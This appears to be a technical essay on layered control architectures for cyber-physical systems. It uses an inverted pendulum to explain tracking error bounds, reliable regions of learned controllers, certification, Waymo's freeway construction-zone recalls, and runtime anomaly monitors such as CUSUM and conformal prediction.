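Takayama and colleagues mention two remedies when a timing condition fails: a slower planner or a faster lower loop. With both poles at −20, the pendulum would settle in 0.29 s, but the delay margin would shrink to a fifth of its value, and any change of target above 0.005 rad (0.3°) would saturate the motor. A designer who considered only the timing condition could satisfy it but violate the contracts with the software and the motor.

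### Tracking error bounds

A tracking error bound is a proven limit on how far the real system strays from the path planned with a simpler model. The pendulum's bound follows from how the rod responds to wind. After a short push, the rod's distance from its target at time t is proportional to t·e^(−4t). This never changes sign, so a gusty wind cannot cause a larger error than a steady one of the same maximum strength. A steady torque of w N·m shifts the rod by w/16 rad, so a wind torque of up to 0.5 N·m causes an error of at most 0.031 rad (1.8°), provided that the motor does not saturate.

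The planner uses the bound to shrink the set of states in which it may plan. If C is the permitted set and ε the bound, the planner may use only

{ r : r + e lies in C for every error e no larger than ε }.

If the rod must stay within 5° of upright, for instance, the supervisor may choose targets only up to 3.2°.

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) makes this step part of a general theory of layered control. It starts from one large problem, in which a machine must complete a task while obeying its physics and safety limits. It divides this problem among a layer that makes decisions, a layer that plans paths and a layer that follows them. Each division drops a requirement that two layers agree exactly, and the paper compensates for the disagreement by shrinking the permitted set.

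The example is a small wheeled robot in a square that extends from −1 to 1 in each direction. The planner treats the robot as a point that can move in any direction, although the real robot has to turn first. The lower layer is assumed to keep the robot within 0.05 of the planned path in each direction, so the path has to stay between −0.95 and 0.95. The robot's destination is a corner region only 0.1 wide. To guarantee arrival, the planner has to aim at the exact center of that region. If the tracking error could reach 0.06, no plan could guarantee arrival.

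Matni and colleagues also give a condition on how fast the lower layer must correct errors. Suppose the planner lets the distance to an obstacle shrink at a rate of at most α times that distance, and the lower layer corrects velocity errors at a rate λ. The machine stays safe if λ is greater than α and the machine starts far enough from the obstacle. The required starting distance is proportional to the initial velocity error divided by λ − α. For an illustrative error of 1 m/s, with α at 1 per second and no overshoot, the machine must start at least 0.25 m away if λ is 5 per second and 2 m away if λ is 1.5 per second.

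One experiment compared protection at different layers in a four-legged robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones. The robot made no mistakes in 140 steps when both the planner and the lower layer enforced this requirement. It failed 5 times when only the lower layer enforced it and 6 times when only the planner did. These are small numbers from one robot, but they agree with the theory that neither layer can fully replace the other.

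### Who supplies the bounds

Checking contracts means comparing their stated bounds with one another, so a wrong bound can pass every check. A contract that gave 15 ms for Schiaparelli's saturation flag would have been consistent with the other contracts even though the figure was wrong. Writing the contract could still have helped, because the supplier would have had to confirm the figure before delivery.

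Many of the bounds in the examples are assumptions. Takayama and colleagues chose a maximum disturbance of 3 amperes per second for their simulation, and engineers would need measurements to justify such a figure for a real installation. Matni and colleagues assumed the tracking error of 0.05. They write that widely used tracking controllers typically don't guarantee such a bound, and that accounting for disturbances and modelling errors across layers remains an open problem. Braun and colleagues expect engineers to need a different kind of contract for machine-learning components, such as one that states probabilities.

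A written assumption can also lack a bound. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a tiny drone that was supposed to follow walls at a distance of 200 mm. The designers had assumed that its estimated position would be "sufficiently accurate", without giving a number. The drone repeatedly hit the wall although its software had no fault. In one case it was 190 mm from the wall but its estimate was 210 mm, so the controller did not move it away. If the designers had stated a maximum error of 20 mm, they could have shrunk the permitted set by requiring an estimated distance of at least 220 mm.

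Factors that nobody listed are harder to deal with. If the pendulum's frame omits wind, a rod at rest at 10° counts as recoverable, but a steady wind torque of 0.5 N·m makes it fall even though every documented condition holds. Di Placido and colleagues propose searching models and code for undocumented assumptions, but they acknowledge that extracting these automatically is still difficult and that only tests or operation can establish whether an assumption is true.

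Braun and colleagues call contracts for automated driving "necessarily incomplete" because no description of the road environment covers everything. Their method also assumes that connecting two valid models creates no new effects, which they admit is not always true. For example, a network between two computers adds a delay that neither model includes.

### What the margins cost

Every bound in a contract describes a worst case, and a design that has to survive all of them at once loses much of its range. For the pendulum, a single formula can combine the limits of several layers. Let w be a steady outward torque from the wind, τ the motor's time constant and T the length of an interruption during which the motor is off. With p = 3.13 per second, the rod is recoverable if

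|z| < 0.204·e^(−pT)/(1 + pτ) − w/9.81.

The table adds the limits one at a time, using the illustrative figures from earlier calculations.

| Limits included | Largest recoverable tilt of a resting rod |
|---|---|
| Motor torque of 2 N·m | 11.7° |
| Also a wind of 0.5 N·m | 8.8° |
| Also a motor time constant of 50 ms | 7.2° |
| Also an interruption of 0.31 s | 0.9° |

An engineer who checked each limit separately would find that the motor can handle the wind, its own lag and the interruption, but the three together leave less than a tenth of the original range. In calm air with working computers, the same motor could recover the rod from 10.1°, so a contract that always requires the rod to stay within 0.9° forbids many states that are usually safe.

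Writing the contract in cases can recover some of this range. For example, if the wind is at most 0.2 N·m, the limit rises from 0.9° to 2.7°. But the wider limit is safe only if something detects when the wind exceeds 0.2 N·m during operation.

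## The region in which a learned component can be relied on

The pendulum's limits of 0.9° and 2.7° both come from an equation, but a learned component, usually a neural network, has no equation that gives its limits. Engineers fit its behaviour to data or let a program find it by trial and error, and afterwards they know mainly how well it performs in situations like the ones it learned from. Those situations, and how often each occurs, make up its training distribution. The component may work far outside them or fail just outside them. The harm an error does depends on the component's role.

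### Five roles

| Role | What fixes the region | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stand-in for a physics model | The simulated cases in its training data, and the physics model's own region | Misleads the program that uses the prediction |
| Anomaly detector | The normal operation recorded in the logs | Causes a false alarm or misses a fault |
| State estimator | The sensor conditions in the data | Makes a sound controller act on a wrong state |
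| Planner | The tasks in the data, and how closely the machine can follow a plan | Sets a target that is unsafe or out of reach |
| Direct controller | The states, machine and delays present in training | Applies a wrong force at once |

A stand-in, or surrogate, replaces a physics model that is too slow for the machine's own computer. Mertoguno and colleagues suggest training it on data that the detailed model generates, at the cost of some precision and correctness. If y is the real behaviour, ŷ the physics model's prediction and ŝ the surrogate's, then

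|y − ŝ| ≤ |y − ŷ| + |ŷ − ŝ|.

Testing a surrogate against the physics model measures only the surrogate's error relative to that model. A surrogate that reproduced the frictionless pendulum equation perfectly would still wrongly predict that a fallen rod swings for ever.

An estimator's mistakes reach the motor through the controller, but an anomaly detector's mistakes don't move the machine unless a program or an operator acts on the alarm. Mertoguno and colleagues accept that such a detector will miss some faults and raise some false alarms, and recommend using it to supplement model-based checks, under an operator's supervision.

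A planner can fail because of the layer below it. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, use human demonstrations to learn a rule that gives a robot's desired velocity at every position. They criticise earlier methods of this kind for assuming that the robot follows the plan perfectly. Their design allows the robot to stray from the planned path by a set distance, and they assume that the resulting tube around the path lies inside a region where the learned rule is bounded and continuous. Because a target that depends only on time could make a delayed robot skip part of the motion, their program chooses the target by comparing the robot's recent path with the plan.

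A direct controller has nothing between its mistakes and the machine, so its region matters most.

### What an average test error leaves open

Developers usually test a network on situations kept out of the training data and report the average error. Suppose a network commands the pendulum's motor, and its torque is wrong by 0.01 N·m on average over the test states. The share of test states with an error of at least a N·m is then at most 0.01/a, so the torque could be wrong by 2 N·m, the motor's full torque, in up to 0.5% of them. The average does not show which states those are, and it gives no information about states that the test left out.

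Two networks can have identical test results but different regions in which they are reliable. Suppose both learned from recordings of the controller u = −25.81 θ − 8 θ' in which the torque never exceeded 1.3 N·m (an illustrative figure). Both copy the controller perfectly in that range, so no test on the recorded data can distinguish them. Beyond it, the first network happens to continue the formula, while the output of the second levels off at 1.3 N·m. The first recovers a resting rod from 11.7°, like the original controller. The second fails above 1.3/9.81 = 0.133 rad (7.6°), because gravity then exerts more torque than the network ever commands.

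### How feedback leads out of the training data

A controller's mistake changes the state of the machine, which is the input for its next command, whereas a network's mistake in labelling one photograph does not change the next photograph. Suppose the learned torque is off by a constant 0.1 N·m. The rod then settles 0.1/16 = 0.006 rad from its target. If the demonstrations kept the rod within 0.05 rad of upright, the learned controller will sometimes have to work at 0.056 rad, where it has no data. If its error is larger there, the rod moves further out.

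Whether this process stops depends on how quickly the error grows. If the error pushes the rod outwards and increases by k N·m per radian of tilt, the linear model becomes

θ'' = −(16 − k) θ − 8 θ',

which is unstable when k exceeds 16. At a tilt of 0.005 rad, such an error is only 0.08 N·m, or 4% of the motor's maximum, and it could easily pass a test near upright. If it keeps growing at the same rate outside the data, the rod falls. Engineers therefore need to know the slope of the error as well as its size.

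In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) study imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's commands. Their training method penalises differences between the network's commands and the expert's, and differences in how those commands change with the state. This deals with the network's own errors, but a machine can also leave the region covered by the training data because it differs from its model or because something disturbs it. To handle these causes, they add an adaptive controller, which needs no training. While the machine runs, the controller predicts its behaviour from the known model, attributes any mismatch to an unknown force, and subtracts a smoothed estimate of that force from the command.

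They prove that the expected distance between the expert's path and the real one is at most the sum of two bounds. One covers the network's errors and shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The other covers model errors and disturbances and doesn't shrink with more demonstrations, so collecting more data from the same conditions can't make up for a wrong model.

Gahlawat and colleagues tested the design on a simulated system with four state variables, using 20 demonstrations for training and 100 runs for the comparison. The learned controller behaved as predicted on the system it was trained for, but became unstable when they added unknown forces and random disturbances. With the adaptive layer, the system was stable again and stayed within a bounded distance of the expert's path.

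The test favours the adaptive layer because the inputs in the test act directly on all four state variables, so the controller can oppose a disturbance to any of them. A quadcopter has twelve states but only four rotors, which cannot directly cancel a sideways push because the aircraft has to tilt first. The proof also requires known limits on how fast the unknown forces grow with the state. The adaptive layer thus has its own region of operation, although an engineer can state it. Pathak and colleagues tried a similar layer on motions learned from two collections of handwriting. They report that it was effective against several types of disturbance, which suggests that the approach is not limited to one artificial system.

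### When only the average matters

Mertoguno and colleagues suggest that a neural network is suitable for applications with "statistical utility", where people expect and can tolerate occasional mistakes, provided that the mistakes are rare enough and overall performance is acceptable. Only average performance matters in such an application, so forecasting a factory's electricity use for the coming month would probably qualify. Where a single error matters, they require a way to detect wrong outputs and limit their effect.

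Control falls between these cases because a machine's inertia limits the effect of short errors. Suppose the pendulum's program runs every 10 ms and 1% of its commands are wrong, applying full torque in the wrong direction. If the errors are evenly spread, there is one per second, and each moves an upright rod's z by about 0.0065 rad, which the next few commands correct. But the same 1% could come as 22 wrong commands in a row every 22 seconds, and those 0.22 s of wrong torque are enough to put even an upright rod beyond recovery. A learned controller's errors tend to cluster in this way because they depend on the state, which changes little from one command to the next. The useful figure for the pendulum is therefore the longest run of consecutive errors, which can't be worked out from the average error rate.

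Mertoguno and colleagues also argue that a well-designed combination of networks can hide the weaknesses of each. This works only if the networks fail in different situations. Networks trained on the same data may share gaps, much as identical copies of a controller share a vulnerability to an attack.

### Training without the real machine

Real data is expensive, and data about accidents is scarce. A generative adversarial network can supply artificial data instead. Its generator produces examples, its discriminator tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. Mertoguno and colleagues warn that without physical models or rules to constrain it, such a network explores a much larger space than the real machine can occupy, so its results will probably violate the laws of physics and may be dangerous to use.

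They use malicious software as an example of the problem. A company can reasonably train a malware detector against a generator, because the aim is to improve that detector. An attacker who wants to get past VirusTotal, a public scanning service, gains little from training a generator against their own detector. That detector develops independently of VirusTotal, so defeating one is no evidence of defeating the other. Similarly, for a machine, success against an artificial opponent counts only if that opponent represents the real system.

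For the pendulum, a program can supply the missing constraint by computing the torque that each step of a generated motion requires, u = θ'' − 9.81 sin θ, and rejecting any motion that needs more than 2 N·m. It would reject a motion in which the rod starts at rest 20° from upright and rises directly to upright, because gravity alone exerts 3.4 N·m at 20°.

A simulator has such constraints built in. Mertoguno and colleagues consider training on physics models "generally safe" because the laws of physics are universal, relatively complete, consistent and independent of context. That may be true of the laws, but a simulator includes only some of them and relies on measured or estimated parameters, so it has a region of operation like any other model. Engineers call the resulting difference between simulated and real behaviour the simulation-to-reality gap.

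Learning by trial and error can widen the gap between simulation and reality, because it selects whatever scores best in the simulator. Suppose a simulator uses the pendulum's equation, which is adequate for small tilts, but leaves out the computer's delay, and it rewards controllers for removing small tilts quickly. The controller with both poles at −20 settles about five times faster than the one with both poles at −4, so training would favour gains like the faster one's. On a real computer, a delay of 50 ms (an illustrative figure) exceeds the faster controller's delay margin and makes it unstable, while the slower one still works.

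Engineers can reduce this risk by varying masses, delays and other parameters during training, so that the controller can't rely on one exact set of values. As with Schiaparelli's randomised simulations, this helps only with effects that someone has included in the simulator. Physics-based training is therefore safe only if the simulator is valid for the states, faults and timings that the learned controller will meet, including those caused by its own mistakes.

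### How learning can widen the region

Hand-designed controllers also fail outside their regions, and learning can help there. A drone's ordinary controller assumes that the sensors and motors work. One established remedy is to diagnose the fault and reconfigure the controller, but a late or false diagnosis can greatly reduce performance. In 2020 Fei and colleagues published Learn-to-Recover, which needs no diagnosis. A network always runs alongside the ordinary controller and adds a correction to the motor commands. According to Mertoguno and colleagues, the correction is zero or very small in normal flight and takes effect with little or no delay when a fault or an attack occurs.

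Fei and colleagues trained the network in a simulator, imitating attacks by replacing a sensor reading or motor command with a random number. The simulator had to run the same estimation and control algorithms as the real drone, and their method allows the simulator to be checked with and without the feedback loop closed. The trained network then enabled real drones to recover from sensor and actuator faults. This was notable because researchers had tested most such methods only in simulation. The result supports physics-based training with a simulator that includes the drone's software as well as its physics.

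Random numbers are only one kind of fault. An attacker might instead send readings that drift slowly and stay plausible, and success against random values is weak evidence that the network could handle such readings.

Mertoguno and colleagues mention Learning Introspective Control, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, as a response to disturbances so large that the vehicle becomes unstable even though its programs work as designed. They give no results from it, so their chapter shows that the agency takes the problem seriously, but not that learning has solved it. Adaptive control has a longer record. Pathak and colleagues list earlier uses of their adaptive method on a small-scale NASA research aircraft and a Learjet, so estimating unknown forces in flight is practical on real machines.

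Learning can bring a controller's region of attraction closer to the recoverable set, but it cannot overcome the limits of the hardware. The pendulum's controller with poles at −4 already covers the whole set for realistic tilts, so a network could at best match it. Learning could help more with a damaged drone, whose ordinary controller may fail in states from which the drone could still recover using its remaining rotors.

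### Certifying a learned controller

Even successful tests of a learned controller cover only a finite number of states. Engineers need a proof to cover a continuous range, but a neural network's formula is too complicated to analyse by hand. In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) train the controller together with a certificate, a second function that is evidence of the controller's safety.

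Their design has a planner with a simple model and a learned controller that makes the real machine follow the plan. Let e be the tracking error. The certificate is a function V(e), related to a Lyapunov function, that is zero when the error is zero and grows without limit for large errors. It comes with an ellipsoid that serves as the tracking error bound. Two conditions must hold for every permitted planner command and disturbance:

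- wherever V is at least 1, V decreases
- wherever V is at most 1, the error lies inside the ellipsoid.

An error that starts with V at most 1 can then never leave the ellipsoid, as with the level set of a Lyapunov function. The ellipsoid is therefore a tracking error bound, and the planner can shrink its permitted area by the ellipsoid's size.

The method has three steps.

1. A program draws sample errors, planner commands and disturbances, and trains the controller, V and the ellipsoid together. Training penalises samples that violate a condition, and it also penalises a large ellipsoid. In addition, the controller learns to imitate a model predictive controller, because its commands might otherwise be poor, especially early in training.
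2. A solver searches for a counterexample, meaning any combination of error, command and disturbance that violates a condition. Unlike a test on samples, this search covers whole ranges of values.
3. If the solver finds counterexamples, the program adds them to the training data and returns to the first step. If none exists, the conditions hold throughout the search range, up to the solver's numerical precision.

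The search can find failures that a comparison with recorded commands misses. The pendulum network whose torque levelled off at 1.3 N·m copied every recorded command perfectly. But if an engineer claimed that it recovers the rod whenever |z| is below 0.204, a solver could return a rod at rest at 0.15 rad as a counterexample. Gravity exerts 1.47 N·m there, more than the network's 1.3 N·m, so the rod falls. Retraining the network with the correct command for that state, full torque, would extend its region.

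Li and colleagues applied the method to three simulated machines: a car with four state variables, a more detailed car model with six, and a quadcopter with ten. The quadcopter's planner modeled it as a point that can move in any direction at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. In a test with obstacles, the planner enlarged each one by the learned bound. The quadcopter avoided them all, and its tracking errors stayed within the bound.

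Sum-of-squares optimisation has handled 24 states, compared with ten for the learned method, but only after engineers replaced the equations with polynomials. The learned method's advantage is that it works directly with sines, cosines and other smooth functions.

The word "certified" may overstate the result, because the procedure also stops after a maximum number of rounds and returns its latest result even if counterexamples remain. Li and colleagues do not state which of the three examples ended without counterexamples. For the six-state car, they compared training with and without the solver on a separate set of random samples. The solver substantially reduced the share of samples that violated a condition, but a valid certificate would allow no violations in the search range.

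Even a complete certificate would apply only to the model. For the quadcopter, the model allows for wind that shifts the aircraft by up to 0.1 m/s in each direction, so the certificate would not cover a stronger gust. The conditions also assume that the controller updates its command continuously, so an engineer would have to account separately for the control period and any delay. Li and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

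### Waymo and the operational design domain

A solver needs equations for the machine and its surroundings, and nobody has such equations for city traffic. Developers of driverless cars therefore describe the region in words, as an operational design domain. This is the set of conditions for which they designed the automated driving system, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. It is a declared region of operation, and the system may still fail inside it.

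Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had included freeways in its domain in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In six separate events in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's report to the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), gives two possible reasons for the May events: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first would be an error in the estimator and the second an error in the planner, but the report does not state whether the parts at fault were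 learned.

Waymo first narrowed the domain. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), it "modified the scope of vehicle operations to restrict freeway driving". It then changed the software of all 3,871 affected cars to recognize construction zones better, give those zones more priority, and slow down when a car detects that it may be in one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

The change was not enough, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident, involving highway patrol vehicles, as a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold traffic back. The DMV noted that the problem had persisted despite the earlier restriction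 and corrections, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides everywhere else, while continuing its service on ordinary streets.

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

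These figures are compatible with the DMV's decision. The average is the relevant number for someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for ordinary trips, and it strongly favours Waymo. But encounters with road workers behind a line of cones make up a tiny share of those miles, so even a high failure rate there would hardly change the average. The failures were also not independent. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on the same day, which is plausible for a fleet that runs the same software, and having many cars does not protect against an error they all share.

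The two responses also differ in how dependable they are. Waymo can use a map to keep its cars off freeways, and can add planned closures to it. But if a crew closes a lane at short notice, the car has to recognise the closure itself. The rule to slow down in a possible construction zone has the same weakness, because it takes effect only after the software has detected one.

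## Detecting during operation that a model has left its region

The pendulum's wider tilt limit of 2.7° is safe only while the wind's torque is at most 0.2 N·m, whereas the contract otherwise allows for up to 0.5 N·m. To use the wider limit, the system needs a monitor, a program that checks during operation whether a model is still within its region. The pendulum has no wind gauge, so its monitor has to infer the wind from the rod's motion.

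### Residual tests

A residual is the difference between a measurement and a model's prediction of it. Mertoguno and colleagues consider cyber-physical systems well suited to tests based on residuals, because their operation is periodic, predictable and confined to a narrow range of behaviour. The pendulum's monitor takes four steps every 10 ms, using the measured tilt θ, the measured speed θ' and the commanded torque u.

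1. It predicts the new speed from the previous readings, as θ' + 0.01 × (9.81 θ + u).
2. It subtracts this prediction from the measured speed to get the residual r.
3. It updates a running sum, g ← max(0, g + r − κ), where κ is a small allowance.
4. It raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold h.

This running sum, called CUSUM, dates from 1954. It is useful here because a wind of 0.5 N·m changes the speed by only 0.005 rad/s in one control period. Suppose the random errors in the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.01 rad/s. A monitor that tested each residual separately, with a threshold that residuals exceed once in 10,000 checks under the permitted wind, would take 32 s on average to detect the stronger wind.

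With κ = 0.0035 rad/s, halfway between the effects of the two winds, the sum tends to decrease in the permitted wind and increases by 0.0015 rad/s per check in the stronger one. A threshold of 0.31 rad/s then gives an alarm after about 2 s of the stronger wind, and about one false alarm an hour if the permitted wind blows all the time. During those 2 s the controller still holds the rod, but the rod could fall if the computers were interrupted.

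The allowance determines which faults the test detects quickly. If the motor fails while the rod is at rest at 0.05 rad, the tolerable control loss is 0.45 s, and recovery takes 0.3 s of that, leaving 0.15 s for detection. The wind test would need about 0.3 s to detect the missing torque. With an allowance of 0.0065 rad/s and a threshold of 0.086 rad/s, the same method needs about 0.14 s, so an engineer would run both tests.

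*UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone anomalies, lists other ways to obtain residuals: state observers, estimation of physical parameters, and parity equations, which are relations that the readings must satisfy if the model holds.

### Scores for unusual inputs

A network that steers by camera images often has no equation that predicts the next image. Its developers can instead calculate an out-of-distribution score, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. One of the oldest is the Mahalanobis distance, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write as

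s = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the input, μ is the mean of the training data, Σ describes how the quantities in x vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The monitor raises an alarm when the score s exceeds a threshold, usually a high percentile of the scores on normal data.

Suppose the pendulum's training data has a standard deviation of 0.02 rad for tilt and 0.65 N·m for torque, with a correlation of −0.8 because the motor normally pushes against the tilt. A tilt of 0.04 rad with a torque of −1.3 N·m scores 4.4. The same tilt with a torque of +1.3 N·m scores 40, although the two torques are equally common in the training data.

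Other scores use different signs of unfamiliarity:

- Density: the monitor estimates how common inputs like this one were in training. This becomes unreliable when an input has many dimensions.
- Reconstruction error: a network learns to compress and restore normal inputs, and the score is the error of the restored copy. A powerful network may also restore abnormal inputs well.
- Ensemble disagreement: several networks trained on different samples of the data make the same prediction, and the score is the variance of their answers.

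Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. In each run of up to 500 steps, they introduced one of nine faults at step 166, and they ran each fault 20 times. The ranking figure in the table is the chance that a detector's score after the fault is higher than its score at the same moment in a normal run, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Ranking | False positives when it catches 95% of faulty moments | Mean delay in steps |
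|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model of the next state | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
| Statistics over a time window | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| Density | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72.0% | 64.2% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |
| CUSUM | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

The detector with the best ranking predicts the next state from the current state and action, so it is a residual test with a learned model. It was also the slowest in the table, because its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. Mittag and colleagues recorded a missed fault as a delay of 334 steps, the number remaining after the fault.

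The eighth detector measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge. It seemed to rank 90% of cases correctly when its scores were compared with those from before the fault, but only 54% when they were compared with those from normal runs at the same point in the flight. The results differed because the score was higher late in a flight, with or without a fault.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming any particular shape for their distribution. The engineer takes n cases that the model was not trained on and calculates a score for each, such as the prediction error |y − f(x)|. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is

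q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The next measurement then lies within f(x) ± q with a probability of at least 1 − α, and the monitor raises an alarm if it does not.

The method also works with a single score for a whole run. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and α = 5%, so the formula selects the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, which matches the permitted 5%. A 5% rate needs at least 19 runs, and a 10% rate needs at least nine. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of monitors for robots that follow written instructions, had only five calibration runs on its real robot and therefore gives no real false-alarm rate.

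The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that this is weaker than requiring independent cases from one distribution. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the chosen threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

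### Why feedback and drift break the guarantee

Successive errors within a run resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the highest smoothed score of each run, which requires only the runs to be exchangeable. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), on power grids, gives another reason to use one score per run. Its controller selects when to rely on the bound, and a guarantee for fixed moments could fail at the moments the controller selects.

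New runs differ from old ones as hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change their habits. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer strictly holds.

Feedback causes a similar problem even if nothing wears out. Suppose an engineer calibrates the pendulum's linear model on runs that stay within 5° of upright. The bound on its error is tiny, so the supervisor permits tilts of 10°. The error of the linear approximation grows with the cube of the tilt, so at 10° it is eight times as large, and the bound fails because the supervisor relied on it. Similarly, the power-grid study's calibration runs used no safety margin, but the deployed controller uses a margin calculated from those runs, so exchangeability holds only approximately. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this dependence on the calibration data "feedback covariate shift".

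One remedy is a stricter threshold. If the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ε, the engineer can replace 1 − α with 1 − α + ε, as *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) does. This requires knowing ε, which must be smaller than the permitted error rate α. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, could not use this remedy because the shifts they estimated in simulated cars exceeded their permitted error rate of 10%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the calibration cases to account for the change in the agent's behaviour.

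Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the permitted error rate during operation:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target rate, γ sets the speed of adaptation, and eₜ is 1 if the latest bound failed and 0 otherwise. Each failure lowers δₜ, which widens the next bound. The long-run failure rate approaches δ however the data change. With their values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the average failure rate after T steps is within 181/T of the target, so guaranteeing a rate within 5 percentage points of the target takes about 3,600 steps, or 36 s at the pendulum's control period. If δₜ starts at δ, the bound can also fail 23 times in a row, over 0.23 s, before it widens to cover everything. Full torque in the wrong direction for that long would put even an upright rod beyond recovery.

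Adapting a monitor during operation can also make it miss failures. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updates its threshold only after successful runs, and on one set of simulated tasks it flagged 94% of failing runs. When it also updated the threshold after failed runs, it counted their high scores as normal and flagged only 29%.

### False alarms and delay

At a control period of 10 ms, a monitor makes 360,000 checks an hour. If it is wrong once in 10,000 checks, it gives 36 false alarms an hour. An engineer might therefore require three alarms in a row, which would add only 20 ms of delay. If the errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of one in a trillion per check, or occur about once in 300 years.

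But the vibration or gust that causes one false alarm is usually still there 10 ms later. Suppose, for illustration, that each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in 3.6 clusters, averaging ten checks each. Of these clusters, 81% last at least three checks, so a monitor that waits for three alarms in a row would still raise 2.9 false alarms an hour. To get down to one a year, it would have to wait for about 100 in a row, which takes a second.

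Such persistence is common in real data. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) found that a hidden Markov model describes the errors of traffic prediction programs well. In this model, an unobserved condition persists for a time and determines how large the errors are. They build this pattern into their detector.

Requiring consecutive alarms also delays the detection of weak faults. If a fault has a one-half chance of raising an alarm at each check, independently of the other checks, the first alarm takes two checks on average, while three consecutive alarms take an average of 14 checks.

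A running sum gives a better trade-off between false alarms and delay. For the pendulum's wind test, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 0.5 s to the delay, so going from one false alarm an hour to one a year increases the delay from 2 s to 4 s. *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives a similar relation for a cyberattack detector, in which the bound on the average delay grows in proportion to the threshold. These calculations assume independent errors. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the probability of any false alarm over a whole episode, which avoids converting from a rate per check. However, a monitor that avoids unnecessary alarms still reacts later.

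### Results on drones and robots

*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (Khushiyant, 2026) analyses 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone, 12 of them with a chipped propeller blade. The method compares how probable each window of vibration data is under models of healthy flight and of a damaged blade. When it detected 80% of the damaged windows, it also raised false alarms in 20.4% of the healthy ones. A new window starts about every 0.67 s, so this would be around 1,100 false alarms per hour of healthy flight. The paper also reports detection rates of 93% for larger chips and 81% for smaller ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is inconsistent with the 20.4% figure.

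A majority vote over all the windows of a flight did much better, but it produces a result only after the flight ends. CUSUM can raise an alarm during the flight, and took about 16 windows to do so. Khushiyant converts this to 21 s, but 11 s is more likely because the windows overlap by half.

Ward and colleagues tested their monitor on a real two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre, with a technician steering it remotely. They had only 14 normal runs for setting and testing thresholds, and 9 failures. The runs lasted between 18 s and 3 minutes, so a false alarm in 12.1% of them means between 2 and 24 false alarms per hour of operation.

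| Evaluation | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khushiyant, vote per flight | 12 of 12 flights | 1 of 6 healthy flights | After the flight |
| Khushiyant, CUSUM | 12 of 12 flights | 6 of 6 healthy flights | 11 to 21 s after the start |
| Ward and colleagues, real robot | 95.1% of runs | 12.1% of normal runs | Score rose before the cable fell in one example |
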